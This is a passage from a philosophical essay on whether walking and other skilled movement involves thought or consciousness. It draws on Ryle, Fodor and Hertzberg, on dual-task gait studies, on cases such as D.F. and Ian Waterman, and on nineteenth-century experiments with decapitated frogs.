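The regress argument refutes the claim that intelligent action always requires a prior act of contemplation. People can still plan before they act, and Ryle accepted that chess players often do. The argument also leaves open whether stored information can guide what a person does without her contemplating it. *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (Small, 2017) discusses an example from the philosopher Carl Ginet, in which someone leaving a room automatically turns the knob and pushes the door. He uses his knowledge that this will open the door without stating it to himself. Having that knowledge is not a further act that he could perform well or badly, so the regress does not arise.

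Philosophers who think that skill consists in knowing facts have relied on this point. Small isn't convinced that it gives them all they need. A woman may know that she can open a door by turning the knob, kicking the door or telling somebody else to open it. Knowing that each method would work doesn't explain why she sensibly chose the knob. It also doesn't explain how well she turned it, since someone who didn't know her own strength might choose the same method and pull the knob off.

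Small objects that if an automatic mechanism makes the choice and controls the force, we cannot credit the woman with the intelligence. In an example Small borrows from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, a man's pupils widen in fading light, and some mechanism guides them, but he does not widen them. Stored information may similarly guide a walker's foot onto a kerb, and the regress argument gives us no reason to doubt that it does. But we would need a separate argument to show that the walker, or anything in her, was thinking about the step.

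### Habit and skill

Ryle regarded only some successful actions as thoughtful. He contrasted skill with habit, and his test was whether a performance merely repeats earlier ones or changes in the light of them. People also acquire the two differently. Recruits learn to bring a rifle to the shoulder by drill, repeating the same motions until they become automatic. They learn to shoot and to read maps by training, which includes drill but also uses criticism and example to develop their own judgment.

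A person can stop thinking about the rules of a skill without the skill becoming a mere habit. Ryle describes a boy who memorises the rules of chess and at first goes over them in his head as he plays. Soon he follows them without thinking of them, and he may even forget how to state them. Ryle holds that the boy still knows how to play, because he avoids forbidden moves and protests when his opponent makes one.

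Ryle uses the pavement walker as an example of someone acting from habit, so in Ryle's sense the walker isn't thinking what he is doing. But walking fits Ryle's description of a habit rather badly. Ryle says a habit, like a reflex, is a "single-track" disposition, one that shows itself in nearly the same way each time. A man on a pavement steps up kerbs, goes round pushchairs and shortens his stride on a slope, and even some of his fastest automatic responses vary with the task. No one drilled him in walking as a toddler, either. He fell over, tried again and did it a little differently, which is closer to training than to drill.

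Ryle could answer that adjusting to one kerb isn't the same as learning from the last. That would still distinguish the pavement walker from the mountaineer, who is learning as he goes, but the distinction would then depend only on learning. Experimenters could also test it by checking whether people's steps improve with practice while their attention is on something else.

Hertzberg thinks the contrast between habit and skill rests on a confusion, because we say that someone acted "automatically" for two different purposes. Sometimes we use the word to explain and excuse a slip, as when a man means to throw out a bag of rubbish but drops his briefcase in the bin and goes on to work carrying the rubbish. We also use it to explain a success by describing a degree of mastery, as when one man never forgets to set the burglar alarm, or another finds his way through London traffic while discussing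 Kant.

According to Hertzberg, Ryle's argument depends on switching between these uses. Ryle wants to contrast thoughtful actions with others that succeed without thought, so he needs the sense that describes mastery. But he also says that a person acting from habit exercises no care or vigilance, a criticism that fits only the slips. If a man walks home without stumbling, it is odd to complain that he took no care. We might say that he didn't need to take any, but that would be praise. Hertzberg concludes that we shouldn't sort actions into attentive and automatic ones, since most of what we do has an automatic side.

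Stina Bäckström and Martin Gustafsson, whom Hertzberg discusses, defend Ryle by considering which questions make sense to ask about an action. We can ask a clown who taught him to trip like that and whether it was hard to learn. If a response is merely automatic, we can ask when it became a habit, or whether the person has any idea why he does it. Hertzberg replies that questions about learning also make sense for effortless habits. Walking is one example, since people often ask parents when their child learned to walk.

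Hertzberg is right that acting without care is no fault in someone who doesn't need to take care. But Ryle can drop the criticism and still distinguish thoughtful action from action without thought. He can ask of the walker, as he did of the marksman, whether he has the skill and is using it now. The pavement walker probably can walk thoughtfully, as he would on ice, but isn't doing so at the moment.

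### The little man who ties our shoes

People who are learning a skill often have to think through the steps, and later they don't. Hertzberg calls it arbitrary to suppose that the thoughts still occur but run too smoothly for anyone to notice. He says that there is no empirical evidence for them, because nobody experiences them, and that they aren't logically necessary either.

Hertzberg's charge is too quick as an objection to hidden processes in general, such as the one that lets people see depth in Julesz's random dots. Scientists can infer a good deal about such processes from what people do, how long they take and what mistakes they make, though evidence of a hidden process isn't yet evidence of a hidden thought. The charge is fairer against someone who assumes that silent thoughts must have guided an action just because it went well.

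In *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1968) proposed that hidden processes explain how people tie their shoes, which most adults do without thinking. He imagined a little man who lives in the head and keeps a library. When someone intends to tie her shoes, the little man takes down a book called *Tying One's Shoes* and reads the first instruction, to take the left free end of the lace in the left hand. He pushes a button labeled with that instruction, wheels and levers turn, and her hand takes hold of the lace. He continues until he reaches the word "end", then puts the book back.

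The obvious objection is that a little man who reads and obeys instructions needs a mind of his own, and presumably an even smaller man inside his head. Fodor thought this was irrelevant because the instructions, not the little man, explained the shoe-tying. The little man was only a "representative pro tem", a stand-in for subpersonal mechanisms that nobody could yet describe. Fodor also suggested that the little man could divide up his work. He might call a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, who supervises workers with simpler jobs, such as looking for signs of a lace or bending the fingers of the left hand. The philosophers Stich and Nichols say Fodor's paper may be the earliest philosophical account of explanations in which people's actions are guided by knowledge they can't consciously access.

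Fodor rejected some of Ryle's views but agreed that doing something well is not a second activity. As Fodor put it, the little man has a pamphlet on speaking Latin but none on speaking Latin fluently, because the fluent speaker does the same thing as the halting one, only better. If speaking Latin well took separate instructions, then following those instructions well would take more, and the regress would return.

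Ryle and Fodor disagree less than one might expect. Ryle was saying what it is for a clown to trip cleverly, and Fodor's theory is about how a body could do that. We can accept both, just as we can say that glass is brittle and still ask what about the material makes it break.

Whether Fodor escapes the regress depends on where the instructions stop. *Ryle's Regress and Cognitive Science* (Tanney, 2009) examines Fodor's 1975 answer, which relies on a comparison with computers. A computer translates a program into machine language, then carries it out without consulting further instructions, because engineers built the computer so that each state physically causes the next. Dennett welcomed this solution, writing that in a computer "a command to dig goes straight to the shovel", or nearly so, without a middleman who has to understand it. On this view, each level of the system requires less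 understanding than the one above it, until none is required.

Fodor also had to explain why this counts as following a rule, since a planet's path conforms to Kepler's laws and we don't say that the planet follows them. His answer, which resembles the usual reply to Searle's falling stone, is that the planet contains no representation of the laws. On his account, a person or animal follows a rule unconsciously when a representation of the rule helps cause its behavior.

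This does seem to stop the regress. Step 2 of Ryle's argument applies only to operations that can be intelligent or stupid, and a switch is neither. But Tanney argues that once the instructions have become mere causes, nobody is following them. Someone who follows a rule can misread it, ignore it or apply it to the wrong case. As a child, Tanney made oatmeal cookies with a cup of milk when the recipe called for a tablespoon. A machine can break down, but it cannot misread its own wiring. Tanney says that if anyone follows a rule here, it is the designer. Tanney adds that avoiding the regress shows at most that such mechanisms are possible, which is no reason to believe that people need them.

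Tanney may be overstating the difference, because a stored routine can go wrong without breaking down. The man who threw away his briefcase made the right movements with the wrong object. The nervous system can also register some errors, as when signals from the leg differ from the signals it predicted. But detecting a mismatch between signals involves much less than realizing, as the man does when he gets to work, that he has thrown away something he needed and should go back for it.

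Carrying out stored instructions is not in itself thinking. A player piano follows instructions on a paper roll, and nobody credits it with thought. A cook can follow a familiar recipe with his mind on something else. Someone who uses "thought" in the broadest sense would care about how flexibly the instructions handle changing circumstances, and stored instructions may be flexible or rigid. If Fodor's theory is true of walking, it explains how people can walk without thinking about it. We would need a further reason to say that something inside them is doing the thinking instead.

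### Ryle's later view of thinking

Ryle made a similar point about perception in a 1956 paper described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An adult may see a misprint where a child sees a word. She could not do this if she had never learned to spell, but Ryle saw no need to suppose that she quickly infers the misprint from the marks on the page and her knowledge of spelling. He held that she may see it instantly, without pondering anything, and that using knowledge one already has need not involve any thinking. By the same reasoning, the pavement walker can use everything he learned as a toddler without thinking.

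Ryle was also dissatisfied with *The Concept of Mind* because it left out much of the thinking that people do without visible action. His example was Rodin's sculpture *Le Penseur*, a man sitting on a rock with his chin in his hand. Suppose such a man is murmuring geometrical phrases to himself. Ryle called this the thinnest description of what he is doing. On a thicker description, he is trying out a line of argument to see whether it leads to a proof. He isn't doing this in addition to murmuring, just as a statesman who ends a war by signing a treaty isn't doing something besides writing his name. Ryle was now applying to silent thought the point he had made about the clown.

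The thick description fits this man but not everyone who thinks, since people also think when they daydream or do a sum. This is one reason Ryle held that there is no general answer to what thinking consists of. He thought we can break digesting or apple-picking down into ingredient processes, but not thinking, although he said theorists naturally want to list its ingredients and how they combine, as a chemist would.

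If Ryle is right, the presence or absence of some ingredient of deliberation, such as prediction, cannot prove whether motor control is thought. But then he has no general rule for excluding motor control from the varieties of thinking, and would have to argue by comparing cases. For example, a mountaineer who leans on a hold is finding out whether it will bear his weight, but it is hard to say what a man walking on a pavement is trying to find out with each step.

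## What does "unconscious" mean here, and how much of movement fits it?

A man walks to the station while talking on the phone, and says afterwards that he walked unconsciously. He may mean that he paid no attention to his legs, that he cannot say what they did even if he tries, or that the control of his legs was not part of his experience, just as the work of his kidneys wasn't.

People often confuse these meanings, but something can be unconscious in one sense and not in another. The man isn't attending to the pressure of the pavement on his heels, yet he can describe it as soon as someone asks. A dancer can give all her attention to her knee and still not know which fibres of her thigh muscle are pulling. An experience may also be too brief or faint to report, as when we wake up knowing that we dreamed but can't say what about. Searle's connection principle concerns a further question,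 whether a state could ever become conscious, and experiments on what people happen to notice cannot settle it.

Researchers test attention by giving people a second task, and test whether people can report something by asking them. They have no separate test for the absence of experience, so they usually infer it from the absence of a report. Much of the argument about unconscious movement is about whether that inference is sound.

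### Walking with the mind on something else

If walking needs attention, someone who does a second task while walking should do one or the other worse. Researchers call this loss the dual-task cost and usually express it as a percentage of how well the person does the same task alone. A woman who walks 100 metres a minute, but only 95 while counting backwards, has a dual-task cost of 5 per cent.

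Kvist, Peterson and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring gait automaticity and prefrontal brain activity during single and dual-task walking*, measured this effect in 44 older adults and 37 people with Parkinson's disease, with an average age of 69 in both groups. Participants walked back and forth along a 30-metre path at their own pace, sometimes while doing an auditory Stroop task. They heard the Swedish word for "high" or "low" in a high or low voice and had to name the pitch while ignoring the word.

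The second task slowed the older adults by only 0.92 per cent on average, compared with 4.35 per cent for the people with Parkinson's. Both groups also answered slightly faster when walking than when standing still, so the older adults were not protecting their walking by neglecting the words. More than a third of the older adults did better at both tasks when they combined them. But naming a pitch may have been too easy to interfere with walking. Kvist and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a reaction-time task disturbed older people's walking less than counting backwards or recalling lists did.

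Kline, Poggensee and Ferris (2014), in *Your brain on speed*, gave younger people a harder task. Twenty healthy adults aged 18 to 39 imagined an empty grid of nine squares and memorised which digit went in each as the digits appeared one at a time on a screen. They placed about half of the digits correctly, and did no worse when walking on a treadmill, at any of four speeds, than when standing. Walking therefore left them enough attention for a task near the limit of what they could do, although they took wider steps while memorising, which is usually a sign that people are guarding their balance.

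These results support the ordinary belief that healthy people can walk without paying attention to it, if "without" means "with very little". They also support the idea that how much attention walking takes depends on the walker. A person with Parkinson's who slows down when she has to name a pitch seems to have been using some attention to walk.

Researchers have also looked for this attention in the brain, mainly in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports executive control. They use functional near-infrared spectroscopy, which shines light through the skull and estimates changes in blood oxygen underneath. The equipment fits on a cap that people can wear while they walk.

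In Kvist's study, people with Parkinson's whose steps were more uneven in timing tended to have more prefrontal activity while walking. Uneven timing is a common sign that walking has become less automatic, so the result fits the idea that these people were using executive control to make up for lost automaticity. The simple correlation was weak, at 0.24. Among the older adults, prefrontal activity rose with age but showed no connection to uneven timing.

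While walking, with or without the second task, the older adults had more activity in parts of the left prefrontal cortex than the people with Parkinson's, even though the second task slowed the older adults much less. If prefrontal activity measured only how much people had to think about their steps, we would expect the opposite. Kvist and colleagues suggest that an ageing brain can compensate for its losses by becoming more active, but only up to a point, which the people with Parkinson's may have passed. They add that testing this would require varying the difficulty of the task and measuring how far each person's brain had deteriorated.

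Results from younger adults are just as mixed. *Validation of fNIRS measurement of executive demand during walking* (Kvist, Bezuidenhout and colleagues, 2024) reports that prefrontal activity rose when 42 younger adults did the Stroop task while walking, and that it was higher in those the task slowed more. Adding the task made no clear difference in the older adults or the people with Parkinson's.

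Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cortical activation and functional connectivity during dual-task walking under different cognitive loads*, had thirty students walk along a narrow strip marked on a treadmill while listening to a series of digits. The students pressed a button whenever a digit matched the one before it or, in a harder version, the one two places back. In the harder version they took shorter, quicker steps, about 108 a minute compared with 96 when only walking. They made more mistakes than when they did the same task standing still, and rated it as much more mentally demanding. Yet brain activity at several points over the prefrontal cortex was lower than when they were only walking.

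When prefrontal activity rises and performance suffers, we have fair evidence that two tasks are competing for executive control, but the activity doesn't show what the person is thinking about. A woman's prefrontal cortex may be active because she is listening for the pitch of a word or worrying about falling, rather than planning her next step. Low activity doesn't show that she isn't thinking, either. Xu's students were working hardest when some of their readings were lowest. The method also picks up blood flow in the scalp, which Xu and colleagues did not measure separately.

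Even a perfect measure of attention would not show whether a movement is unconscious in the other two senses. A person who walks while memorising digits may still faintly feel her legs swinging and her feet landing. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that we experience only what we attend to, which would mean she has no such feeling, but a dual-task experiment cannot establish that theory of consciousness.

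### Corrections that people don't notice

To find out what people can report about their own movements, researchers secretly disturb a movement, see whether the person corrects it, and ask what they noticed. In a 1986 experiment by Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc, people looked at a light that appeared off to one side and pointed to it as accurately as they could. On some trials the light jumped a short distance while their eyes were still moving towards it. Vision is poor during rapid eye movements, and none of the participants could report that the light had jumped. They also couldn't see their hand once it had begun to move.

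Their hands still went to the new position. Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping*, a review co-written by Pélisson and Prablanc, report that the end of the reach shifted by the same distance as the light. The corrected reaches took about as long as ordinary ones, and the hand sped up and slowed down just as smoothly. People who correct a reach on purpose tend to take longer and add a second small movement at the end.

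The jump had to be small for this to work. When people look towards something off to one side, their eyes usually land about 10 per cent short and then make a second, smaller movement. People don't notice an error of 10 to 20 per cent in that first landing, so a jump within that range seems no different to them from the normal inaccuracy of their own eyes.

People can also correct a movement before they notice the change that made the correction necessary. Castiello (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to grasp an object that sometimes shifted just as the hand set off, and to say "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the shift. When the object shifted, the hand reached its peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds instead of the usual 120, which Castiello took as the start of the correction. The "Tah!" came 420 milliseconds after the shift.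 People were just as slow to say "Tah!" when they weren't reaching, and corrected just as quickly when they didn't have to speak, so doing both at once did not cause the delay.

The gap of more than 300 milliseconds probably exaggerates how late participants became aware, because a person needs time to start saying a syllable after noticing something, whereas the hand was already moving. Castiello's conclusion about conscious experience also depends on the assumption that the "Tah!" marked when that experience began. Still, the delay in speaking is unlikely to account for the whole gap, so the correction probably began before awareness.

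Both experiments changed the target, while Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod changed what people saw of their own movement. In *Limited conscious monitoring of motor-performance in normal subjects* (1998), people drew lines straight ahead of them on a tablet. A mirror hid the drawing hand and showed them the line from a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line to one side by up to 10 degrees, so people had to draw at an angle in the other direction to make it look straight. They succeeded, but when the researchers asked which way their hand had gone, they tended to say more or less straight ahead. They seem to have judged their hand's position by the line they saw and disregarded what they could have felt in their arm.

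*Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories* (Kannape, Barré and colleagues, 2014) describes a similar experiment with walking. Fourteen young adults walked less than two metres towards a target in a virtual room, guided by a life-size on-screen figure that copied their movements. On most trials the figure veered 5 to 30 degrees to the left or right, and the walkers had to turn the other way to bring it to the target. After each walk, they said whether the figure had moved as they had.

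When the figure veered by 5 degrees, they turned by 3.3 degrees on average to compensate, yet on 92 per cent of trials they said it had matched their movement, compared with 96 per cent when it really had. At 15 degrees they said it matched on slightly less than half of the trials, and at 30 degrees they hardly ever did.

The walkers also repeated the experiment while counting down from 200 in sevens. They walked more slowly but compensated by about the same amount, an average of 7.7 degrees compared with 7.6 without counting. Counting made them worse at noticing deviations of 10 and 15 degrees. So they could correct their direction without attending to it and, when the deviation was small, without being able to say that anything had been wrong.

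On average, however, people compensated for little more than half of the deviation, and this compensation concerned where they were heading. Corrections that follow a sudden muscle stretch, such as long-latency reflexes, are faster still. They happen within tens of milliseconds and need separate treatment.

### Does failing to report something mean not experiencing it?

The best-known evidence that people can use vision without experiencing it comes from a woman known as D.F., whose brain was damaged by carbon monoxide in 1988. She could still see colours and fine textures, but she could no longer recognise objects by their shape or tell whether a pencil was upright or on its side. Yet when someone held out the pencil, she reached out and grasped it normally.

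Goodale, David Milner and colleagues examined this ability in experiments published in 1991. They showed D.F. a slot set at different angles and asked her to hold a card at the same angle. She did badly. When they asked her to post the card through the slot instead, she turned it to nearly the right angle as her hand moved forward. She also could not show the width of a block with her finger and thumb, but when she reached for the block, her hand opened to suit its width. Later, Goodale and Aftab Patla found much the same in walking. D.F. raised her feet to suit the height of obstacles in her path about as well as other people did, though she judged their height poorly.

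Milner and Goodale explained these results by a division of labour between two pathways from the visual areas at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs down into the temporal lobe and supports recognition and conscious sight. The dorsal stream runs up into the parietal lobe and guides movement from moment to moment. D.F.'s damage was mostly to the ventral stream. If conscious sight depends on the ventral stream, the vision that guides a hand or foot is unconscious in everyone. Healthy people would fail to realise this because they also consciously see what they are reaching for or stepping over.

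Thomas Schenk questioned whether D.F. was guiding her hand by sight alone. She had always been able to feel the block at the end of each reach, and might have used that to adjust the next one. In 2012, Schenk used a mirror to have her reach for a block that she could see but not touch, and her grip no longer suited its size. In reply, Goodale and Milner's group had D.F. touch a block at the end of every reach, but kept that block the same size while the one she saw varied. She could not learn the seen block's width by touch, yet her grip suited it again. This suggests that she used sight to set her grip but also needed to feel that she was grasping something.

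The more philosophical objections concern whether D.F. really has no experience of the shapes she can use but cannot report. Ian Phillips has raised this doubt about people with blindsight, arguing that they may have degraded experiences and be cautious about calling them "seeing". Signal detection theory distinguishes a person's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell two situations apart, from how much evidence they require before saying that something is there. Two airport guards might see equally well on the scanner, but one stops every passenger whose bag shows a faint shadow, while the other stops only those whose bags show a clear outline. If we counted only the bags they stopped, we would wrongly think that the second guard had poor eyesight.

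The same distinction matters for the walkers in the virtual room. When the figure veered by 10 degrees, they rejected the match on 26.5 per cent of trials, but they rejected only 4.2 per cent of true matches, so they must have been picking up something. On the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, sensitivity is the difference between these two rates once each has been converted to a distance on a normal curve:

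*d′* = *z*(0.265) − *z*(0.042) ≈ −0.63 + 1.73 = 1.1

A sensitivity of zero would mean that the walkers couldn't tell deviated walks from accurate ones. Someone with a sensitivity of 1.1 and no preference for either answer would have rejected about 71 per cent of the deviated walks and 29 per cent of the accurate ones. The same walkers could therefore look mostly unaware or mostly aware of a 10-degree deviation, depending on how willing they were to say no.

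At 5 degrees, caution explains much less. The walkers' sensitivity was about 0.3. At that level, someone with no preference for either answer would have rejected 56 per cent of the deviated walks and 44 per cent of the accurate ones, which is close to guessing. Yet the walkers still corrected their path. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that Phillips's objection applies well to moderate disturbances and less well to small ones.

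Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, offer some evidence that differences in caution don't explain why some people notice less than others. They had people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick or by leaning with the whole body, and asked whether the cursor had followed their movement. People whose answers changed more sharply as the deviation grew also noticed smaller deviations. Fasola and colleagues argue that we would not expect this if some people were simply more reluctant than others to report a mismatch. But everyone might still have been about equally cautious. People rejected the match half the time when the deviation reached about 27 degrees with the hand and 22 degrees with the body. Kannape's walkers did so at only about 15 degrees, so there is probably no single size of error at which people become aware of their own movements.

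D.F.'s experience might also be degraded rather than absent. She still sees colours and textures, and some of her visual experience could carry information about shape that is too poor to describe or match with a card but good enough to help her hand. On this view, she has this experience in both tasks but makes better use of it when posting. Asking her seems unlikely to rule this out, since she would presumably give the same answers either way.

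The philosopher Wayne Wu (2020) objects to relying on her answers. People have to introspect to report an experience, and Wu argues that introspection has no access to states of the dorsal stream. If so, people would fail to report dorsal vision whether or not they experienced it, so the lack of a report is no evidence that they don't. Wu claims that the argument for unconscious vision fails, without claiming that the dorsal stream is conscious. A defender of Milner and Goodale could reply that an experience someone can never notice, remember or mention is hardly theirs. But this reply assumes that experience has to be available for report, which Wu questions.

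Researchers may also sometimes have asked about the wrong thing. In the 1986 experiment, people didn't know that the light had jumped, but once their eyes had landed they could see where it now was. Gaveau and colleagues attribute the correction to a comparison between the light's updated position and the hand's estimated position. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that people guided their hands by consciously seeing the light. Being unaware of the jump and of their own correction doesn't mean they were unaware of the light itself.

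*Abnormalities in the awareness of action* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 2002) describes an experiment in which the choice of question mattered. People moved a robotic arm with their left hand, which made a second arm stroke their right palm with a piece of foam. Without telling them, the researchers delayed the stroke by up to 300 milliseconds. Nobody noticed a delay, but the longer it was, the more ticklish people found the stroke. If the researchers had asked only about delays, they might have concluded that the delays did not affect anyone's experience.

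Similarly, people can feel some of the effect that a hidden signal has on their movement without knowing the cause. *Action Evaluation Is Modulated Dominantly by Internal Sensorimotor Information* describes an experiment in which a signal that people could not see changed the speed of their movement about 200 milliseconds after it appeared. People still rated their movements as smoother when the hidden signal matched the visible one, and most of them seem to have based their ratings more on how the movement itself had gone than on where it ended.

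These objections show that there is much better evidence that people can't report some of their corrections than that they don't experience them. They don't show that people experience every correction they make. Whether people experience the vision that guides a foot over an obstacle is still an open question, and more experiments of the same kind probably won't answer it, because they all rely on what the person reports.

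### A man who has to think about each step

Ian Waterman's case shows what walking is like when a person has to think about it. In 1971, when he was 19, an illness destroyed the nerves that carried touch and the sense of limb position from his body below the neck. He could still feel pain and temperature, and the nerves to his muscles still worked. But when he tried to move an arm, it went somewhere he hadn't intended, and he couldn't tell where without looking. At first he couldn't even sit up.

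According to Jonathan Cole, a doctor who has studied him for many years, Waterman taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning each movement in advance. It took him more than a year to learn to stand and walk. He looks at the ground and his legs as he walks, and he can't daydream. If the lights go out while he is standing, he falls. By his own estimate, walking across a flat, well-lit floor takes more than half of his attention, and rough ground takes all of it.

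His case fits Blakemore and colleagues' description of how people who have lost sensation in a limb may feel the limb fade away when they can't see it. Without signals from the leg itself, the nervous system can estimate the leg's position only from its own commands and from sight.

Waterman's walking is conscious in every sense that ordinary walking is not. He attends to where his legs are, can say what he is doing with them, and knows their position through the experience of seeing them. He also has to think about his knees, which Ryle's mountaineer can mostly ignore while he thinks about the ice and the next hold.

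Waterman's case is evidence against the idea, which Ryle and Hertzberg both resisted, that ordinary walkers have the same thoughts as a beginner but too quickly to notice. If they did, his walking should have become like theirs with practice, but after decades he still has to look and plan. Other people more plausibly walk by a different method, which uses signals he no longer gets and doesn't require them to think about where their legs are. One man with an unusual illness can't show that this method involves no thought at all, only that it doesn't involve the kind he has to use. His case also doesn't show whether skilled people move worse when they attend to their movements, because he has no other way to walk.

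### From the destination to the muscles

The goal of an ordinary walk is usually conscious. The man on the phone knows he is going to the station. He may think only about his call for several minutes and not attend to his destination, but he could still easily report it. People sometimes set off for the shop and find themselves on the road to work, which suggests that a goal can also drop out of mind and stop guiding the walk.

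In rare cases, a person's hand does something they never set out to do. Blakemore and colleagues describe a patient with an "anarchic hand" who picked up a pencil and began scribbling with her right hand, then said she had not started the action herself. They suggest that in such cases the sight of an object is enough to set off a familiar movement because the patient's intentions no longer hold it back. The patient can see what her hand is doing, and the movement seems so alien to her because she is still aware of her goals and knows she doesn't want it.

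Choosing a path and a foothold can be conscious or not. A hiker may stop to compare two stones, but if she steps on the flatter one in the middle of a conversation, she is probably not attending to the choice and may not be able to say afterwards that she made it. She can miss small changes of direction entirely, as Kannape's walkers did. We can't safely say that she had no experience of the stones, since they were in plain view.

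She also has some awareness of stepping, but it seems to follow the movement she expects more closely than the one she makes. According to Blakemore and colleagues, the physiologist Benjamin Libet found that people feel themselves begin a movement about 80 milliseconds before it begins. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* (2023) describes an experiment in which Patrick Haggard and Elena Magno used a magnetic pulse to disturb the part of the brain that sends commands to the right hand. The pulse delayed the hand considerably but had little effect on when people thought it had moved. Blakemore and colleagues take results like Libet's to mean that we are normally aware of the predicted consequences of a movement and learn about the actual ones only when the two differ enough. That would explain why a walker who expects one more stair is startled by the floor, and why she doesn't notice the many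 small corrections that keep her steps close to what she expected.

The commands to the muscles lie below this level. People can feel effort or a calf tightening, but these are sensations of what the muscle is doing. Nobody reports being aware of the command that made it contract, or of how the nervous system worked out that command from the height of a kerb. Blakemore and colleagues admit that it is not yet clear which parts of motor control people can become aware of, but they think the commands are unlikely to be among them. The commands are therefore the best candidate for something unconscious in all three senses, although here too the claim that they are not experienced at all rests on the lack of any report or other sign that they are. Paying attention doesn't seem to make people aware of them. Waterman has attended to his walking for most of his life, and he plans where his leg should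 go, not which signals to send to it.

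## What can a body do without its brain?

If an animal's legs can still step after researchers have severed their connection to its brain, stepping does not depend on anything that only a brain can do. Physiologists have long known that bodies without brains can make surprisingly useful movements. In the nineteenth century, they argued for decades about whether such movements were signs of a mind.

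### The frog that changed legs

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger published experiments on decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) describes the most famous one. The experimenter hangs the frog up and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acid, and the frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter then washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off the foot that did the wiping and applies the acid again. The frog usually wipes with the other foot or rubs its thigh against something nearby, rather than just waving its stump.

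The first wipe looks like a simple reflex, an involuntary response that follows a stimulus in a fixed way. The second is harder to explain as a reflex, because the stimulus is the same but the movement is different. The frog seems to be trying to get rid of the acid and to have found another way to do it. Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces its own consciousness, separate from the brain's. According to the biologist T. H. Huxley in *Has a Frog a Soul* (1870), Pflüger held that a kitten with a divided spinal cord has two souls, one in front of the cut and one behind it.

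Pflüger's most capable ally was the English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes, who thought that choosing a means to an end was the sign of sensation and will. Lewes expected to find any behaviour that his opponents took as a sign of will in a healthy animal in a headless one too. They would then have to say that both animals had a will or that neither did.

Lewes cut a frog's spinal cord about halfway down its back. When he irritated the front of the body, the frog crawled with its front legs and dragged its hind legs, which seemed paralysed. But when he put acid on the hind legs, they tried to crawl while the front legs lay still. Lewes argued that if lying still proved that the hind legs had lost their will, it proved the same of the front legs, which were still connected to the brain.

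This argument leaves out a difference in spontaneity. A healthy frog moves without prompting, whereas Huxley reported that a frog without its cerebral hemispheres, the uppermost part of the brain, can jump and swim but never does so spontaneously. Lewes at first counted spontaneity as a second sign of will. He later dropped it, arguing that so-called spontaneous actions also have stimuli, which we merely fail to recognise.

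The philosopher Rudolf Lotze, who opposed Pflüger from the start, suggested that the frog's nervous system had learned these movements while the frog still had a brain, and now carried them out mechanically. But headless frogs cope with situations they are unlikely to have met before. If an experimenter pulls one leg out at a right angle to the body and irritates it with acid, the other leg slowly rises to the same odd position and wipes it. This counts against the idea that the frog is repeating a particular movement it has practised. Lotze could still say that it had learned a more general way of bringing one foot to the other.

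Huxley accepted that the spinal cord could deal with an entirely new problem, but he still thought it might be a machine. He compared it to a repeater, a watch that strikes the hour when its owner presses a button. He also noted that if something irritates the foot of a man whose spinal cord is badly damaged halfway down, the man's leg jerks up, but he feels nothing and cannot stop it. Huxley inferred that the cord below the injury plays no part in the man's consciousness, and that the same was probably true of the frog.

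This inference has the same weakness we saw in the case of D.F., who could post a card through a slot but could not report the slot's angle. The man uses his brain to say that he feels nothing. If the lower part of his spinal cord had an experience of its own, his report would not reveal it. Huxley conceded in 1874 that logic could not refute someone who believed the cord had such experience, though he found the belief absurd.

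In the same lecture, Huxley accepted one side of Lewes's dilemma. He said that consciousness accompanies what the body does without influencing it, as a steam whistle accompanies a locomotive without helping to drive it. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism. If he was right, purposeful movement in a frog or a person is no evidence that consciousness is in control.

### Why the experiments did not end the argument

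Klein distinguishes two disputes about the frogs. One was about what a frog can do after losing a particular part of its nervous system. Early reports were often vague about how much of the brain the experimenter had removed, but later ones were more careful, and physiologists came to agree. A frog without its cerebellum, for example, cannot jump. If it keeps the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, it can still turn over when someone lays it on its back. Without the medulla it cannot turn over or breathe on its own, yet William Rutherford reported in 1871 that it still switches to the other foot when it loses the one it prefers for wiping. So a leftover piece of brain does not explain Pflüger's result.

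The other dispute was about whether purposeful movement is a sign of consciousness. Both sides could accept every result, and both argued from the similarity between the spinal cord and the brain. William James thought that their arguments could "eat each other up to all eternity". One side reasoned that the cord acts intelligently without consciousness, so the brain's intelligence may be just as mechanical. The other reasoned that the brain's intelligence goes with consciousness, so the cord's probably does too.

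Klein argues that the dispute ended around 1900 because research into mechanical explanations was flourishing, not because of any particular experiment. A 1911 textbook by the Harvard physiologist Walter Cannon explained to students how to carry out Pflüger's experiment, then simply told them that purposive movements are not necessarily intended. Klein regards this as a convention physiologists had adopted rather than a discovery.

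He seems right about consciousness, because explaining how the spinal cord moves a leg does not show whether the movement comes with any experience. But physiologists could now study how the cord produces movement without settling that question first, and they learned a good deal about stepping.

### How a spinal cord produces steps

In each step, flexor muscles bend the leg and swing it forward, and then extensor muscles straighten it to carry the body's weight. The two muscle groups have to alternate, and so do the left and right legs. In the early twentieth century, the leading explanation came from the physiologist Charles Sherrington, who thought that stepping was a chain of reflexes in which each movement produces sensory signals that set off the next. If so, a leg that sends no signals to the spinal cord should be unable to keep up a rhythm.

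Thomas Graham Brown tested this on cats in Sherrington's laboratory and published the result in 1911. As Calabrese and Marder (2026) recount in *Blue plaque review series*, he cut the nerve roots that carry sensory signals from the hind legs into the spinal cord. He also paralysed all the hind-leg muscles except the pair whose movements he was recording. Then he cut the cord higher up, and this cut acted as the stimulus. The ankle bent and straightened rhythmically, almost as it did in cats that still had sensation in those muscles. Graham Brown concluded that the cord produces the rhythm and signals from the legs adjust the steps to the surroundings.

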